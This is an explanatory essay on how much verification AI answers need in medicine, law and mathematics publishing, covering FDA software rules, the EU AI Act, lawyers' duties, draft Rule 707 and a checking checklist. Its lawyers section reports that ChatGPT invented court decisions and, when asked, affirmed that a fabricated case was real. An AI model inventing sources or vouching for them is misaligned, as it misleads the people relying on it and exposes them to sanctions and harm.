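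People support this approach because it concentrates checking where mistakes do the most damage. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) backs it and warns that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers, which benefit from lighter rules for low-risk products, but patients also lose if a harmless tool waits years for approval.

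The position has two weak points. Makers can describe a product as merely informative even though users act on its answers, and small risks add up across many users. Slightly wrong advice about a common painkiller may do no harm to most people, but a million users will include some with liver disease, whom it could hurt. Anyone assessing the stakes has to consider how people actually use the product and how many people use it.

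The framework also doesn't determine which kind of evidence a high-risk system needs. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" similar to how doctors are evaluated. Medical schools test doctors on a range of cases without being able to inspect their brains, so this approach fits London's position better than Rudin's.

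The paper has no legal force. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, it is neither draft nor final guidance, contains 26 discussion questions, and doesn't address whether the FDA has the authority to do what it proposes. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments by November.

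### A sepsis alarm and a face match

Two imaginary cases show where the positions differ. In the medical case, software monitors hospital patients' vital signs and raises an alarm when it predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nobody can explain why it raises a particular alarm, but in a large trial, 17% of patients with suspected infections died when doctors used it, compared with 20% when they did not. In the legal case, a program compares a face in a shop's security video with two million photographs and identifies one man as the thief.

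| Position | Sepsis alarm | Face match |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated accuracy is enough | Use it, because the trial shows that it saves lives | Accept it if tests on similar videos show very few false matches |
| People must be able to review each high-stakes answer | Don't rely on an alarm that doctors cannot review in time | Exclude it unless the defence can examine and contest the match |
| The standard rises with the stakes | Start antibiotics after an alarm, but don't send patients home because there was none | Use it to find a suspect, but require other evidence for a conviction |

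Requiring reviewable answers gives the worst result for the sepsis alarm. The hospital would give up saving three lives per 100 patients because doctors cannot reconstruct a prediction that they have good evidence for. The trial measured the combined effect of the software and the doctors using it, including their mistakes in using it, so its result is the evidence the hospital needs for its decision.

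Accuracy alone is misleading in the face match. Suppose the program wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000. Among two million photographs, it would still produce about 20 false matches. If the thief is in the collection and the program finds him, there are about 21 matches, and without other evidence each man has less than a 5% chance of being the thief. Reporting only the best match narrows the list, but that match may still be an innocent man who looks very similar.

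Reviewing the match by eye doesn't solve this. The program chose the man because he resembles the thief, so an examiner who sees the resemblance has little independent evidence. A phone record that places him in another city is much better evidence, since the program didn't choose him based on his phone's location.

In both medicine and criminal justice, it works best to require more checking when the stakes are higher, and to judge the stakes by what people will do with the answer as well as by the answer itself. An unnecessary dose of antibiotics usually does less harm than untreated sepsis, so it is reasonable to rely more on the software when it raises an alarm than when it doesn't. Similarly, a false match leads to an interview for an innocent man if the police use it as a lead, but could send him to prison for years if a jury treats it as proof. Accuracy tests and reviews of individual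 answers are two ways to meet the standard, and which one helps depends on what a reviewer could realistically discover.

### When US medical software escapes device rules

US law uses the possibility of review to decide which software the FDA regulates. Since 2016, software that advises healthcare professionals has not counted as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA (2026) sets out:

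1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as continuous heart readings.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

The statute is binding, while the FDA's interpretation of it, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final but contains only recommendations. Software that fails a criterion isn't illegal, but it falls under the rules for devices. The law therefore combines two of the positions. It relies mainly on doctors when they can review the software's recommendations, and lets the FDA require evidence from the maker when they can't.

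The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the patients the software is for and the information it needs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the individual patient. A doctor who learns that the software never received a kidney test result has a reason to doubt this recommendation. A description of the validation study, by contrast, shows how the software performed on other people. Much of the information the FDA counts as a basis for review describes the software's track record, so an opaque system might satisfy the criterion if its maker documented it well.

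The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review its recommendations. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency still oversees it as a device. The sepsis alarm would also be a device, both because it is urgent and because it analyses continuous signals. In a note on the January guidance, Covington (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are "time-critical".

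The criterion concerns what the maker intends and provides, not whether doctors actually review anything. The FDA acknowledges that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions and says that some developers may need to test whether users can do the review. Measuring how often doctors accept deliberately wrong recommendations would be a better test than asking whether they find the explanation clear.

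Doctors' organisations are resisting responsibility for checks that doctors may be unable to perform. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that these organisations want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This makes economic sense for general testing, because a maker can pay for one large study that thousands of clinics would otherwise each have to repeat. But the maker's testing can't replace every check at the bedside, because only someone who knows the patient can notice that the record describes a different person.

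### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts more weight on the people who use a system. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the circumstances in which it may fail. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output.

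High-risk systems include some medical devices and AI that helps judges research or apply the law. The Act doesn't require an overseer to check every answer or trace how the system produced it, so an accurate but opaque system could comply. Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for the police and border authorities. Two people who compare the same similar faces may make the same mistake, so one of them should ideally look for a different kind of evidence.

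Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Lawyers and invented citations

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties of competence and honesty to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of some contracts against the contracts themselves, and found them accurate, may not have to read the rest. The lawyer is then relying on the tool's track record, and the sample size matters because thirty accurate summaries are still compatible with an error rate of almost 10%.

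Lawyers have less discretion over how much to check in court filings. The opinion requires them to review AI output, including citations, and correct any errors before they submit it. The opinion is only advisory, but courts enforce their own rules. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have support, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry.

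In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. The lawyers kept defending the decisions after the court questioned them, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Two years later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not a strong enough deterrent. She removed three lawyers from the case and publicly reprimanded them for citations that AI had made up.

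The decision formula explains why courts have so little patience with lawyers who cite invented cases. Looking up a case takes about five minutes, or $25 at $300 an hour, and almost always reveals whether it exists. If the possible loss is $5,000, the check is worthwhile when the chance of an invented case is above 0.5%, even before counting the harm to the client and the court's wasted time. The lawyer also has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

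### AI evidence without an expert

A court also has to decide whether a jury may hear an AI's answer. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses' methods, including any AI tools, to be reliable, but it doesn't clearly apply if nobody testifies as an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

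The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the original version applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee received more than 70 written comments. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether a party should always have to provide an expert, and some thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

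In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to show that the evidence rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also receive notice so that it had a fair chance to respond.

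For the face match, this would be a real improvement over testimony from an employee who only pressed the button. But an expert on an opaque program may be able to explain only how it performed in tests. A judge who accepted that explanation would in effect be treating demonstrated accuracy as enough, though the defence could still question the expert about false matches and the video's quality. The requirement could also be expensive, and a defendant with an AI analysis that supports his innocence might be unable to pay for an expert.

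Furman notes that the rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements made outside court, probably doesn't apply to AI, because nobody can cross-examine a program. This could equally be a reason to exclude the program's output, since courts distrust hearsay largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin looks to hearsay law for a solution.

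Rule 707 was still a draft in late 2026. The committee that oversees changes to court rules sent it back for further study in June, and the advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether such a rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

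A very accurate but opaque system would therefore fare differently under each set of rules.

| Rules | Could the system satisfy them? |
|---|---|
| US exclusion for software that advises professionals | Possibly, for non-urgent advice with good documentation; otherwise it is a device |
| Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act | Probably, if users can interpret its output and overrule it |
| US lawyers' professional duties | Yes for some tested tasks, but the lawyer must still check every citation in a filing |
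| Draft Rule 707 | Possibly, if an expert can show that it is reliable |

### What publishers ask of mathematicians

Publishing rules are mostly about who is responsible for a result. Since 2023, arXiv, the server where mathematicians share papers before publication, has held authors fully responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it. It asks them to report significant use of AI tools that generate text and doesn't allow them to list these tools as authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, takes a similar position and asks authors to disclose which tool they used and how.

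These rules give authors a reason to check, but they don't specify what to check. An author could disclose the AI tool, accept responsibility and attach a valid Lean proof, though no specialist had ever read the formal statement. Kallel and El Louadi therefore want journals to require a named reviewer for the statement, credit that person and, where possible, pay them. Their proposal also has four levels of assurance for formal results:

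1. A kernel has accepted the proof.
2. The authors have also put the statements in separate files, so that others can audit them.
3. A named expert in the field has audited the statement.
4. Someone has also argued in print that the formal statement matches the original question.

Kallel and El Louadi place OpenAI's ten August results at level 2. Moving from level 1 to level 2 makes the statement easier to verify, but it doesn't mean that anyone has verified more of it. A reader who needs assurance that the theorem answers the right question should therefore treat the two levels alike and look for level 3. The levels also combine separate properties in one scale. They say that OpenAI's unit-distance result from May in effect reached level 4, but this was because mathematicians had rewritten and checked the proof by hand. Reporting who checked the proof separately from who checked the statement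 would be clearer.

Kallel and El Louadi also ask developers to disclose how many problems they attempted, how they selected them, what the failures cost, and how many hours people spent reviewing the statements. The number of attempts makes no difference to a proof that a sound kernel has accepted, but it matters for written proofs, where more attempts make it more likely that a wrong proof will pass. The number would also help journals estimate how many reviewers they will need.

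### Choosing a standard

Someone with an AI answer in front of them can choose how much checking to require in six steps:

1. Write down the action that depends on the answer, what a mistake would cost, and who would bear that cost.
2. Find out whether a law, court, employer or journal already requires a particular check, and treat it as the minimum.
3. List the available checks and do the cheapest useful one. Add another only if it would prevent more loss than it costs.
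4. If the harm would be irreversible or would fall on someone who had no say, or if somebody could profit from a mistake, get independent evidence about this particular answer even when the formula doesn't justify the cost.
5. If nobody can check the answer, rely on it only if the system has a good record on similar questions and the possible loss is acceptable. Otherwise, choose an action that one can undo, or do without the answer.
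6. Record what was checked, how and by whom, so that the next person doesn't mistake a quick look for a full review.

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that she can end her lease with one month's notice. If the answer is wrong, she will owe $3,000 in extra rent, and she can't easily take the notice back. Reading the notice clause takes five minutes. If she values that time at $5 and reading the clause would reveal 90% of mistakes, the check is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong answer is above about 0.2%. The lease may not settle the question, because local law can override it, so she should also check the housing authority's website before she sends the letter.
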